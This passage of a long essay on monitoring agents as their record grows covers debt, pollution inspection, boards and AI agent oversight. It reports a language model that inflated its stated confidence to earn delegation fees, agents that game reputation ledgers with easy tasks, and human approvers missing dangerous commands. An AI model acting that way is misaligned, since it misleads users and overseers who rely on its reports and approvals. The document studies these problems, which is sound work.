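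The payment rises as the threat becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.1%, the bank would have to pay £10 million to prevent an average loss of £1 million, so it would leave the risk manager idle, even though his diligence would cost only £10,000. A direct check on his work would then be worth up to £990,000 to the bank. The check would be worth the same amount in the original case, with a 1% threat, because the bank would pay £10,000 instead of £1 million.

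### Letting the operation grow and shrink

Economists have also designed contracts for large losses. *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, by Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, considers a manager whose unseen effort makes accidents less frequent but cannot prevent them all. One motivating case is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas refinery. The principal bears the whole cost of each accident because the manager could never pay for it. She can adjust his pay and the size of the operation he runs.

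Suppose he runs ten plants. Neglecting safety would save him effort worth $800,000 a year and raise the average number of accidents from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. By the same calculation as in Chen and colleagues' contract, each accident must reduce his expected future pay by at least $800,000 / 0.2 = $4 million, or $400,000 per plant.

If that future pay is worth $10 million, one accident reduces it to $6 million and a second soon afterwards to $2 million, which is too little to deter him. Chen and colleagues' principal would now start watching him. Here she cannot observe his effort, so she closes plants until his temptation is small enough for the remaining pay to deter him. With b for the loss of pay per plant, W for his expected pay before the accident and X for the number of plants, the new number is

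(W − bX) / b, or X if that is smaller.

In the example this is (6 − 0.4 × 10) / 0.4 = 5, so five plants close.

His expected pay recovers as long as there are no more accidents. If he discounts the future at 10% a year, it takes about four years before he could have another accident without losing more plants. The principal may have to wait even longer before opening new ones, because every extra plant increases what he can gain from neglect. Unless expansion is very cheap, she allows it only once he has enough future pay to lose. She starts paying him even later, and stops if there is an accident.

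The agent's authority therefore grows after good results and shrinks after bad ones, unlike in a delegation ratchet. The principal gives him more plants because he has more to lose, and her estimate of the accident rate never changes. She sees every accident but never monitors his effort.

The damage an accident causes does not affect the size of the punishment. An accident that costs $50 million and one that costs $5 billion both reduce the agent's expected pay by $4 million, because the punishment depends only on what he gains from neglect and how much neglect raises the accident rate. The damage does affect whether the plants are worth running.

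Biais and colleagues assume that the principal can pay for every accident, however large. This assumption becomes harder to believe as the operation grows. If expansion is cheap, the manager discounts at 10% and accidents happen once every 20 years on average, growth of 2% a year is enough for the operation to expand without limit in the long run, and the cost of each accident grows in proportion. A principal with finite wealth would eventually face an accident that ruined her.

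The model also assumes that the principal knows the accident rates with and without care. Inferring them from a clean record would take a very long time for rare accidents. Even with known rates, the contract would work poorly for extremely rare accidents. Suppose neglect raised the rate from one accident in 1,000 years to three. Each accident would then have to cost the manager $800,000 / 0.002 = $400 million in future pay. With only $10 million to lose, he could safely run no more than one-fortieth of a plant. For such risks, the principal needs some way to check the precautions directly.

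### Rewarding those who survive a disaster

*Risking Other People's Money*, by DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi, describes managers who choose to take on the risk of disaster. In one example, a project earns 10 a year on average and is worth 100. By secretly selling insurance against disaster, the manager can add 2 a year to profits and gain the full benefit himself, but this creates a 5% yearly risk of destroying the firm. He gambles whenever 2 is more than 5% of his expected future pay, which means whenever that pay is worth less than 2 / 0.05 = 40.

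If the risk of disaster were 1% instead of 5%, it would take future pay worth 200 to stop him, twice the value of the whole project. As with the bank's risk manager, the less likely the harm is, the more pay it takes to prevent it.

The two models differ in what an observer would see beforehand. In Biais and colleagues' model, the manager loses his stake through accidents. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, he can lose it through poor ordinary results, because his contract lowers his future pay when profits disappoint. He then starts to gamble, and profits improve. A principal who watched only for disasters would find none and might take the higher profits as a reason to monitor him less.

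DeMarzo and colleagues also suggest paying a bonus to managers whose firms survive a disaster that everyone can see. If a building stands through an earthquake, the builder probably did not cut corners, whereas the absence of an oil spill may be luck. In their example, a manager whose future pay has fallen to 30 could receive a bonus of 10 if a disaster strikes and his firm survives. This restores the 40 needed to deter him, but costs the firm only 0.5 a year on average. Noe and Young's bank could save money in the same way if it could tell when the threat had arrived. It could then pay the £1 million only when it had survived the threat, at an average cost of £10,000.

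This works only if the principal can recognise a disaster without relying on the agent. The bonus must also reward survival without creating a new incentive to misbehave. DeMarzo and colleagues consider giving managers options that pay out when other firms collapse, but note that this would give the managers a reason to bring down their competitors.

### Records built from easy tasks

An agent can also get a misleading record without financial bets, by choosing which tasks to accept. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which proposes rules for delegating tasks to AI agents and people, warns that if a public ledger records how each task turned out, an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk ones.

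Suppose agent A completes 99% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while agent B completes 99.5% and 90%. If A accepts only easy tasks and B accepts equal numbers of both, A's overall success rate is 99% and B's is about 95%. A principal who chose by overall success rate would give a hard task to A and face a 40% chance of failure instead of 10%. If A kept completing easy tasks at the same rate, she would become more confident in this mistaken choice.

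Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with separate credentials for particular kinds of work, and judging how an agent works as well as what it delivers. For long or critical tasks, they recommend monitoring the process, as Foster and Young do for funds. This is harder with AI agents because a model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside it.

They also propose giving agents more authority as their reputations grow. An agent with a low reputation would face mandatory oversight and limits on the value of its transactions, while one with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention. If its reputation suddenly dropped, it would lose its permissions at once. Like Biais and colleagues' principal, this system narrows an agent's authority after failures, and it relies partly on the agent having future earnings to lose. But, as with Sobel's adviser,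 good conduct in small transactions is weak evidence of good conduct in large ones, and withdrawing the agent's permissions would not undo a ruinous first failure.

The proposal partly addresses this by treating high-stakes work separately. In areas such as health care and critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only for the task at hand, and where appropriate a person would have to approve it first. An agent that had made a thousand successful small payments could make the next small one unsupervised, but would still need approval for a payment large enough to ruin the principal.

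## Experiments on agents and on the people who watch them

Requiring a person to approve large payments protects a principal only if that person reads what she approves. The reputation models also assume that agents protect their reputations for as long as they benefit from doing so, and that monitors check about as often as they should. Experimenters have tested these assumptions on students, paid software testers and, recently, a language model.

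### Borrowers who repay for longer than they should

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, turned Kreps and Wilson's theory into a lending game. One borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender knew what had happened before. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for one set of sessions. A lender got 10 if she refused the loan, 40 if she lent and the borrower repaid, and −100 if he defaulted. An ordinary borrower got 60 for repaying, 150 for defaulting and 10 if he had no loan. The experimenters gave 33% of borrowers different payoffs that made repaying their best choice. Lenders knew this percentage but not which kind of borrower they faced.

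A lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is 11/14, or about 79%. As in the chain-store game, she lends with n periods left, counting her own, if the borrower's reputation is at least (11/14)^n. For a borrower who has received and repaid every loan so far, the theory predicts:

| Period | Reputation needed for a loan | Borrower's reputation | Chance of a loan | Chance that an ordinary borrower repays |
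|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 15% to 24% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 30% | 33% | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 38% | 38% | 64% | 65% |
| 6 | 49% | 49% | 64% | 58% |
| 7 | 62% | 62% | 64% | 44% |
| 8 | 79% | 79% | 64% | 0% |

After a lot of practice, the players behaved roughly like this, except that borrowers repaid more often and until later in the game than they should have. Camerer and Weigelt show that this would be rational if lenders thought there was a 0.17 probability that a borrower preferred to repay for reasons of his own. They call this belief a "homemade" prior. If 17% of the ordinary borrowers really were like that, the share of reliable borrowers would be 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.17 = 44%. The remaining borrowers would then repay for certain through period 4, one period longer than before.

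The theory did worse when the payoffs changed. It predicts that in the later periods an ordinary borrower repays just often enough to keep lenders undecided, so his repayment rate depends on their payoffs, while his own payoffs determine how often they lend. If defaulting paid him 100 instead of 150, he would repay just as often, but lenders from period 5 on would lend 44% of the time instead of 64%. It seems odd that lenders should trust a borrower less when he has less to gain by defaulting.

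Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got much the same results as the first experiment when they used its payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. A homemade prior could not explain this, and the prior they estimated from their own data did not match the earlier 17%.

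Schmidt also tried to repair the theory by assuming that players expect mistakes. In the standard version, a single default proves that the borrower is the ordinary type. Suppose instead that moves are random 10% of the time, so that 5% of intended repayments turn into defaults. If lenders expect ordinary borrowers to default in period 7, a default then lowers a reputation of 99% to 84%, which is still enough for a last loan, but lowers a reputation of 90% to 32%, which is too low. Similarly, real creditors often send a reminder to a dependable customer who misses a payment but a debt collector to a doubtful one.

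When Schmidt fitted this model and several others to the experimental data, some of them explained the deviations quite well, but the size of the correction they needed varied across experimental designs. A principal can therefore expect good conduct early and lapses near the end, but the theory doesn't reliably predict when the first lapse will come. These lenders also saw every default for free, so the experiments test whether agents protect a reputation but not whether principals know when to stop paying for checks.

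### Students under inspection

In Cason and Gangadharan's test of Harrington's inspection scheme, 114 students each made 61 choices between complying with a rule and violating it. In the strict group, everyone should comply below the cost threshold given earlier, which rises with the chance of release, and violate above it. The students there behaved as follows:

| Cost of complying | Chance of release after passing an inspection | Predicted violations | Observed violations |
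|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |

At a cost of 200, the better chance of release reduced violations by only 12 percentage points, or 18 points once the students had more experience, although in theory it should have made every violator comply. At a cost of 375, violations fell by 17 points, although the better chance of release should have made no difference. The prospect of lighter treatment therefore improved conduct, but much more gradually than in the theory. In the lenient group, students violated between 73% and 93% of the time when violating was profitable.

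Cason and Gangadharan explain the gradual response with a model in which people usually choose the better option and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. With two options whose values differ by D, the chance of choosing the better one is

1 / (1 + e^(−D/μ)),

where μ measures how error-prone people are. This chance is 95% when D is three times μ and 73% when D equals μ. It is only 50% when D is zero. Aversion to risk added nothing to the explanation.

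The cheapest inspection schedules save money by making compliance only just worthwhile, but by this formula, an agent who is almost indifferent violates nearly half the time. Cason and Gangadharan avoided such settings because earlier experiments had shown that people need more than a marginal incentive to learn the best behaviour. A principal who cuts her checks to the theoretical minimum should therefore expect more violations than the theory predicts. She needs to make compliance more than barely worthwhile, so the savings calculated for these schemes are overstated.

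None of the students behaved like a committed type. Each violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15% of the time. This fits poorly with the idea that some people are honest whatever the incentives, although violations here, unlike defaults in the lending game, did not take money from another player.

Cason and Gangadharan also describe a 1993 tax experiment by James Alm and colleagues, which compared auditing a cheat's next two tax returns with auditing his earlier ones. Auditing future returns deterred less, because a player could cheat until he was caught and then report honestly for two periods. An employer who finds a false entry and still has the old ledgers may therefore deter more by checking them than by announcing stricter checks in future. Pollution inspectors usually can't do this, because they can't measure last year's emissions.

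### A language model that earns a fee for being used

In the game that Arghal and colleagues designed, an AI agent reports its confidence before each task, and the user either delegates the task or does it herself. Suppose success is worth 100 to her. Doing the task herself costs her 50 and always succeeds, while the agent charges 10 and may fail. She does better by delegating if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent succeeds at 90% of the tasks that are easy for it and 20% of the hard ones, and it can tell which kind it faces. An honest agent reports its true chance of success, whereas a strategic one reports whatever confidence will earn it the most fees.

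The game has two periods. In the second, a strategic agent has no future to protect, so it reports high confidence on every task if that is what gets it hired. The user's best response depends on the agent's reputation for honesty and for ability:

- She may distrust it and never delegate. If 30% of tasks are easy for the agent and there is a 20% chance that it is honest, a report of high confidence means only a 44% chance of success.
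- She may delegate only when the agent reports high confidence. If 60% of tasks are easy and the chance of honesty is 50%, such a report means success about 73% of the time. A report of low confidence can come only from an honest agent with a hard task, so she does that task herself.
- She may delegate whatever the agent reports, which Arghal and colleagues call blind trust. If 95% of tasks are easy and the chance of honesty is only 20%, a strategic agent might as well report at random, and even a task reported with low confidence succeeds about 85% of the time.

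Blind trust requires great confidence in the agent's ability and some doubt about its honesty. If the user were sure that the agent was honest, a report of low confidence would mean a 20% chance of success, and she would act on it. Blind trust is also only one possible equilibrium, since the same reputation supports another in which she delegates only after a confident report.

In this model, a better reputation makes the agent's reports less reliable. In the first period, a strategic agent with a hard task weighs the present fee against the next one. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always bluffs. If a failure would lose the user's trust, it always bluffs when the present fee is worth more to it than an 80% chance of losing the next one, and otherwise bluffs only some of the time. In the latter case, it bluffs more often the more the user trusts it, because a trusting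 user is more willing to blame a failure on bad luck.

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete. The model bluffed 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicts that the agent always bluffs.

Like the borrowers in the lending game, the model was more honest than the theory's selfish agent. Its stated expectations suggest that it held back from bluffing because it underestimated how much the user trusted it. On average, it put the chance that she would delegate after a confident report at 68%, when she was certain to. It also expected to receive less than half of its next fee when that fee was safe. Given those expectations, its choices were nearly always consistent with maximising its fees,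 so a model that judged the user's trust better might bluff more.

Nobody told the model its chance of success on real multiple-choice mathematics questions. When asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and answered 73% correctly. The game's incentives doubled that gap and made the reports less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time within it.

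Arghal and colleagues calculate that, with the distortion measured in the main experiment, a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she could gain from delegating to an honest agent. Most of this loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the model distorts its reports, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. However, the calculations use a formula in place of a real user, and the experimenters built the conflict of interest into the game. The results show how a model behaves when it earns fees for being used, but not how often AI systems in ordinary use have such an incentive.

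### What counts as complacency

The best-known experiment on people who monitor automation is by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993). Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught far fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very well under both systems.

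Parasuraman and his colleagues took this as evidence of complacency caused by automation. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that nobody can call a monitor complacent without knowing how often she should look. A person with three tasks has to look away from each some of the time and will miss some failures as a result, so a missed failure alone doesn't show that she looked too seldom. Even the employer who chose her reviewing hours perfectly had undetected harm in 1% of months.

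*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard. It assigns penalties to the way people divide their attention in a flight simulation like this one, and calculates which pattern of looking has the lowest total penalty. That pattern was the same however reliable the automation was.

That can be consistent with the one-period rule, under which a more reliable agent deserves less checking, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose a warning stays visible for 10 seconds, a look takes 1 unit of effort, and a missed failure does harm equal to 1,000 of those units. If the automation fails once every ten minutes, a look every 10 seconds has a one-in-60 chance of finding a failure and prevents about 17 units of harm on average. If the automation becomes ten times as reliable, the look prevents 1.7 units, which is still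 more than the effort it takes. In both cases the monitor should look exactly once every 10 seconds, because looking more often would find nothing new and looking less often would miss some warnings. Looking stops being worthwhile only when the automation is about 17 times as reliable as it was at first, and she should then stop altogether.

In work of this kind, a monitor who checks a machine less as it proves reliable is making a mistake, though the same behaviour would be sensible for someone deciding how many hours to spend checking a ledger.

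The sampling model gives mixed results when applied to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency from growing trust should have made them less so. This is evidence against complacency as the explanation for their poor results, but it isn't conclusive. People also improve at a simulator with practice, which could hide a simultaneous decline in vigilance. The standard for efficiency also depends on the costs assumed in the model, which the monitors may not have shared.

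### One dangerous command in a long session

The largest recent test of human monitors comes from the AI company Anthropic, which wants its customers to rely on them less. Its programming agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. In "auto mode", an automatic classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default for many customers and reported an experiment comparing it with human approval.

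A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The proportion was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

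| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it, instead of 6.

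It is harder to say whether the testers were complacent. A developer whose time is worth $72 an hour and who needs five seconds to read a request spends 10 cents of her time on it. If a dangerous command would cost her $10,000 and she recognises half of those she reads, then under the one-period rule she should read every request as long as more than one in 50,000 is dangerous. A tester working on somebody else's practice code faced no such loss, so approving without reading may have been a sensible way to finish the job. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than they would be in their own work.

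The fall from 17% to 5% has several possible causes. A tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has learned that dangerous ones are rare, so some decline follows from Bayes' rule. He is also more tired. Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the command's timing was random, those who encountered it after 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. An experimenter could separate learning from tiredness by showing some testers a harmless but obvious error early on. That would teach them that errors occur but leave them just as tired.

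Testers can fail to stop a dangerous request because they don't read it, or because they read it and don't recognise the danger or act on it. The catch rate is therefore the share of testers who read the request multiplied by the share of those readers who stop it. A rate of 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven read the request and all of them stopped it, or that everyone read it and about six in seven either saw nothing wrong or assumed the command could do no harm in a practice environment. Sending fewer requests might help testers who skip them, while those who read and miss the danger need a clearer explanation of what the command does. If readers were equally good at stopping dangerous requests throughout a session, the share of testers who read them fell by about 70% from start to finish.

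Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result because it built the classifier. It designed the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, so a study that tests clearly dangerous commands favours it. The comparison also leaves out how often people and the classifier would stop safe commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. These objections weaken the comparison more than the finding about people, because the 13.6% figure is worrying however well the classifier performs. But that figure comes from testers who had nothing at stake, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the rate at which developers protect their own systems.

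Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice depends on people reading more carefully when more is at stake, which is one of the five signs of rational monitoring listed earlier. The experiment could not show whether they do, because every tester had equally little at stake.

### Reading the record and still missing the error

People can also miss errors when they are trying to find them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of twelve people each, using an agent that operates a web browser and logs its steps. Participants in the first study worked at a large technology company and were already familiar with such agents. They supervised three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser.

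Of the attempts that ran to completion, one in nine went wrong when the task was to put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart, five in ten when it was to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and ten in twelve when it was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart contained two. This participant had done the check that many of Anthropic's testers may have skipped, but had checked the agent's log rather than the cart.

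The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. Investors in a hedge fund needed to see how the manager got his results, because they could not have caught him from the results alone. A tidy summary of an agent's process is less useful than that kind of access, because every step can sound sensible even when one is wrong.

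For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, so it could easily have failed to detect a real gain in accuracy, and its estimate of the rise in confidence is rough too. Still, a display that makes checking quicker and more reassuring but no more accurate serves badly anyone who uses her own checks to decide how much to trust the agent.

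Her mistakes can then lead to larger ones. In the earlier example, the employer chooses how many hours to review, at $100 an hour, with $10,000 at risk. If harm really occurs in 3% of months, her best choice is 1.1 hours, which catches two thirds of it. But if the rest is never discovered and she treats what she finds as all the harm there is, her records will eventually show harm in 2% of months. At that rate the best review seems to be 0.7 hours, which catches half. Her records then show 1.5%, so she cuts the review to 0.4 hours and catches a third. Once her records show 1%, the best review by the same formula is zero hours, so she stops. She has followed the evidence at every step and ends up $90 a month worse off than if she had kept to 1.1 hours.

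Collecting that much evidence would take a bookkeeper's employer many years, but a person who approves hundreds of an AI agent's actions a week could go through the same steps much sooner. She can keep her monitoring from declining by having someone plant known errors in the work. If she catches two out of three planted errors, a recorded error rate of 2% means a true rate of about 3%.

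## Field records: lenders, regulators, boards and users of AI agents

Few principals plant errors to test their own attention, so researchers who study how monitoring changes in real work have to use records kept for other purposes, such as loan contracts, inspection logs, lists of directors and the usage data of AI companies. These records show how closely a principal monitored an agent, and sometimes what happened afterwards. They rarely show what she believed about him, so the five tests described earlier have to rely on how she responded to outcomes, stakes, failures and changes of agent, and on whether she kept some random checks.

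### Who borrows without a monitor

Diamond's model predicts that borrowers with the best records sell debt directly to investors, that those with middling records borrow from banks that monitor them, and that those with the worst get no credit. Denis and Mihov (2003) tested this kind of pattern on 1,560 new borrowings in *The choice among bank debt, non-bank private debt, and public debt*. Credit quality was the main influence on where a firm borrowed. The strongest firms used public markets and the middling ones used banks, but the weakest could still borrow from non-bank private lenders. Mihov reports in his dissertation on the same borrowings, *Pecking order in the sources of corporate borrowing*, that larger and more profitable firms were also more likely to issue public debt, so a good record was only one of the differences between these borrowers.

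*Capital Structure and Debt Structure* (Rauh and Sufi, 2008) examines the debts of 305 randomly chosen rated companies from 1996 to 2006. Among companies rated A or better, commercial paper and similar flexible borrowing from investors supplied almost 15% of capital. The figure was 8% at BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating, and zero below that. Weaker companies relied on bank loans with collateral and tight covenants, which are conditions a borrower must meet, such as a limit on dividends.

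Weak companies also issued long-term bonds, which a simple reading of Diamond's model rules out. These bonds usually ranked behind the bank loan and had looser covenants. Many had a clause that put the bond in default if the company defaulted on any other debt, so bondholders could rely on the bank to monitor the company. As Rauh and Sufi point out, Diamond meant his model to describe the choice between bank loans and commercial paper, and it fits that choice well.

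Rauh and Sufi also followed 140 "fallen angels", companies that the rating agency Moody's downgraded from investment grade, because comparing strong companies with weak ones does not show that lenders respond to news. Between the year before the downgrade and two years after it, secured debt rose by about 12 percentage points as a share of the companies' total debt, mostly because of bank loans. The pattern was almost the same among 64 companies that Moody's downgraded purely for business reasons, such as weaker demand. Monitored lending thus returns after bad news, even when the managers' borrowing decisions did not cause the downgrade.

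Some of the other evidence on monitoring is weaker. Breaches of bank covenants become much more common as ratings fall. Rauh and Sufi take this as a sign of closer monitoring, but a company in trouble would breach more covenants even if its bank watched it no more closely. Regulation also explains part of the fall in commercial paper, because money market funds may not hold unrated paper and agencies rate it only for investment-grade companies. Weak companies also lack other kinds of flexible borrowing, though no such rule prevents them from using those.

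*Behind the Debt IPO Decision*, from the Smith School of Business, summarises a study in which companies got their first bond rating an average of 9.5 years after first selling shares to the public. They tended to choose a time when they looked good, after strong profits and high share returns. Even so, the researchers found no unusual number of downgrades in the following years, so investors do not seem to have trusted them too early. By the time they were rated, the companies were also growing more slowly and had steadier cash flows, so investors were lending to a safer business as well as one with a longer record.

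A borrower may also leave its bank because the bank is in trouble. Pour (2016) notes that the number of British companies issuing ordinary bonds for the first time rose in 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis. Someone who looked only at the growth of unmonitored debt could mistake a shortage of bank credit for increased trust in borrowers.

Lenders do well on the tests these studies can apply, since they adjust their monitoring in response to news and resume it after failures. The test about stakes is harder to apply because ratings of this kind measure the chance of default, not the size of the loss. They cannot show whether lenders watch the largest loans most closely.

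### Plants that lose their good standing

American air pollution regulators openly use a plant's record to decide how closely to watch it. Most plants are in compliance. A plant with a known violation is classed as a violator, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can label it a high-priority violator if its offences are serious or repeated. For *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2018), Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer collected the records of 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. The table gives averages per plant for each quarter.

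| Status | Chance of an inspection | Chance of a new violation | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | 0.3% | $40 |
| Violator | 23.4% | 3.2% | $610 |
| High-priority violator | 39.6% | 9.3% | $8,050 |

A plant in good standing can still expect an inspection about every three years, compared with about every eight months for a high-priority violator. Plants in compliance receive roughly 86% of all inspections because they account for 96% of the records. The regulators keep checking agents with good records, as the fifth test recommends.

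Regulators may even inspect compliant plants more than the search for violations alone would justify. The table's figures work out to about 4 new violations per 100 inspections of plants in compliance and 24 per 100 inspections of high-priority violators. A regulator who only wanted to find violations would move inspections from the first group to the second until one more inspection would find as many violations in either. The comparison is rough, because plants report some violations themselves and an average is a poor guide to what one more inspection would find. Regulators may also be right to inspect compliant plants to deter violations.

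A plant needs more than time to regain its good standing. One Texas refinery became a high-priority violator in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a benzene leak. A minor release the next year brought twice the fine of similar earlier releases. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after two investments in pollution control that included better monitoring equipment.

The same pattern holds in the wider data, where high-priority violators that had not invested in the previous quarter always kept that status, while 49% of those that had invested returned to compliance. A little of this pattern comes from the method Blundell and colleagues used, because they treated some plants' release from the high-priority list as evidence of an investment, but such cases make up less than 5% of the investments they counted among these plants.

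The regulators also considered the stakes, setting inspection rates partly by a plant's size and by whether the local air already failed national standards. Plants that made large investments while in compliance, probably to expand production, were more likely to be in violation over the next two quarters. Blundell and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that the EPA more often sued plants with recent large investments, which the earlier researchers attributed to closer scrutiny. Expansion may also have caused more violations, so this only suggests that regulators look again when a plant changes.

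In the version of the paper published in 2020, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimate the effect of escalating fines for repeat offenders. Without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher if total fines stayed the same, or fines would have to be 519% higher to keep damage at its present level. The simulation behind these estimates changes only the fines. In the 2018 version, the researchers explain that they left inspection rates unchanged because they could not tell how different rates would change what regulators learn. The estimates therefore support harsher fines for repeat offenders, but they do not test whether regulators should inspect good performers less.

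Lighter inspection can also serve as a reward, but only if inspections are a burden. The 2018 estimates put the burden of one inspection at the equivalent of an $8,200 fine, but they are so uncertain that it could be zero. High-priority status costs a plant the equivalent of $10,900 a quarter beyond the extra fines and inspections, and that estimate is much more precise. Plants may care more about the label and its effect on their reputation than about the inspections.

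### Barges, spills and small fines

The US Coast Guard gives ships a high or low priority when they enter a harbour. *Governance and Performance* (Moffett, Bohara and Gawande, 2004) describes the policy, which dates from 1985. A ship gets high priority if it has recently had an accident or a safety violation, or if it has gone a year without an inspection or six months without monitoring. The time limits apply even to ships with clean records, which may look safe only because nobody has checked them lately. The policy was less formal for American vessels, but inspectors said that they examined those with bad records more intensively.

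Moffett and colleagues tested how well this worked on 4,896 American tank barges from 1986 to 1998. Before any correction, 10% more inspection hours went with 1.1% fewer pollution incidents. But inspectors may spend more time on barges that have already polluted. When the researchers tried to correct for this, more inspection went with more pollution.

The correction relies partly on whether inspectors had withdrawn a barge's safety certificate, which the researchers used to predict inspection hours independently of spills. But a barge that loses its certificate is probably more dangerous, so this information is not independent of spills. The study does not establish whether the inspections prevented pollution.

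It does show that inspectors could recognise a bad barge, since barges on which they found 10% more faults went on to have 2.4% more large spills. In Harrington's scheme, operators under strict inspection should improve their barges to escape it, which would weaken or reverse this link. Moffett and colleagues conclude that the Coast Guard targeted its inspections incompletely, or that its penalties were too small. Most penalties were small, with 92% of 3,050 recorded cases ending in a fine of $1,000 or less. A principal who resumes monitoring after a failure, as the third test requires, can still achieve little if the agent loses nothing when she finds a fault.

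Moffett and colleagues also report that legal action sharply reduced large spills, but that result rests on very few events. Legal action followed only 0.2% of inspections, or about 100 of the study's 48,524 yearly barge records. The average rate implies only one expected large spill among those 100, even if legal action had no effect.

Pollution incidents were least common about 1.75 years after a barge's last inspection and became more common after that. Crews may have grown careless or equipment may have worn out, and either would be a reason to reinspect barges on a schedule. Incidents were also more common soon after an inspection, probably because inspectors tended to visit barges that had already caused trouble.

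### Boards and long-serving chief executives

Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model predicts that a successful chief executive will end up with a less independent board. Graham, Kim and Leary (2020) examined this in *CEO-board dynamics* with data on boards from 1920 to 2011, comparing the same company and the same executive over time. Boards become more independent when a new chief executive arrives, then less independent the longer he stays, especially if the company does well. He also becomes more likely to chair the board, which puts him in charge of the people who are supposed to monitor him.

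Boards appear to pass two of the tests, since their independence falls most after informative good results and recovers when the agent is new. But both learning and bargaining would produce this pattern, so it cannot show which one explains it. Tenure also has only a small effect. Graham and colleagues find that it matters much less than a board's tendency to keep its existing structure.

When a company hires its chief executive from outside, board independence falls at first and rises later, which contradicts the simple account. The board presumably knows less about an outsider than about somebody it has watched for years, so if it were updating on evidence, it should monitor the outsider more at first. An outsider with other offers may be able to demand friendly directors, but that would not explain why independence rises later.

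Lighter monitoring of a proven executive may be good for shareholders. Graham (2017), in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, notes that too much oversight can keep able managers from deciding quickly, so in theory the most talented should receive less of it. However, Graham and colleagues find that share prices tend to rise when a powerful chief executive dies in office, which suggests that some boards had kept them too long. This is unusually direct evidence of investors' beliefs, though not of the board's, and the price rise could also reflect hopes of a takeover.

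Independence is an imperfect measure of monitoring, because a director with ties to the chief executive may still read the accounts carefully. The executive can also influence the board by chairing it. *CEO Board Dynamics* (2019), an appendix to an earlier version of the study, divides the century into three periods. Across them, the link between long tenure and a less independent board generally weakened, while the link between tenure and chairing the board grew stronger.

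From 2004, regulators required companies listed on the two main American stock exchanges to have a majority of independent directors. Kim and Lu, in *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power*, compared companies that had to change with those that did not have to. Chief executives at the companies that had to change filled unusually many senior posts with people hired or promoted during their time in charge. Outside directors depend on senior managers for much of what they know, so a board could become formally more independent without learning any more than before.

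### Users who stop approving each step

Users of AI agents go through a similar change in months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on the company's logs to describe how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 used it in over 40%.

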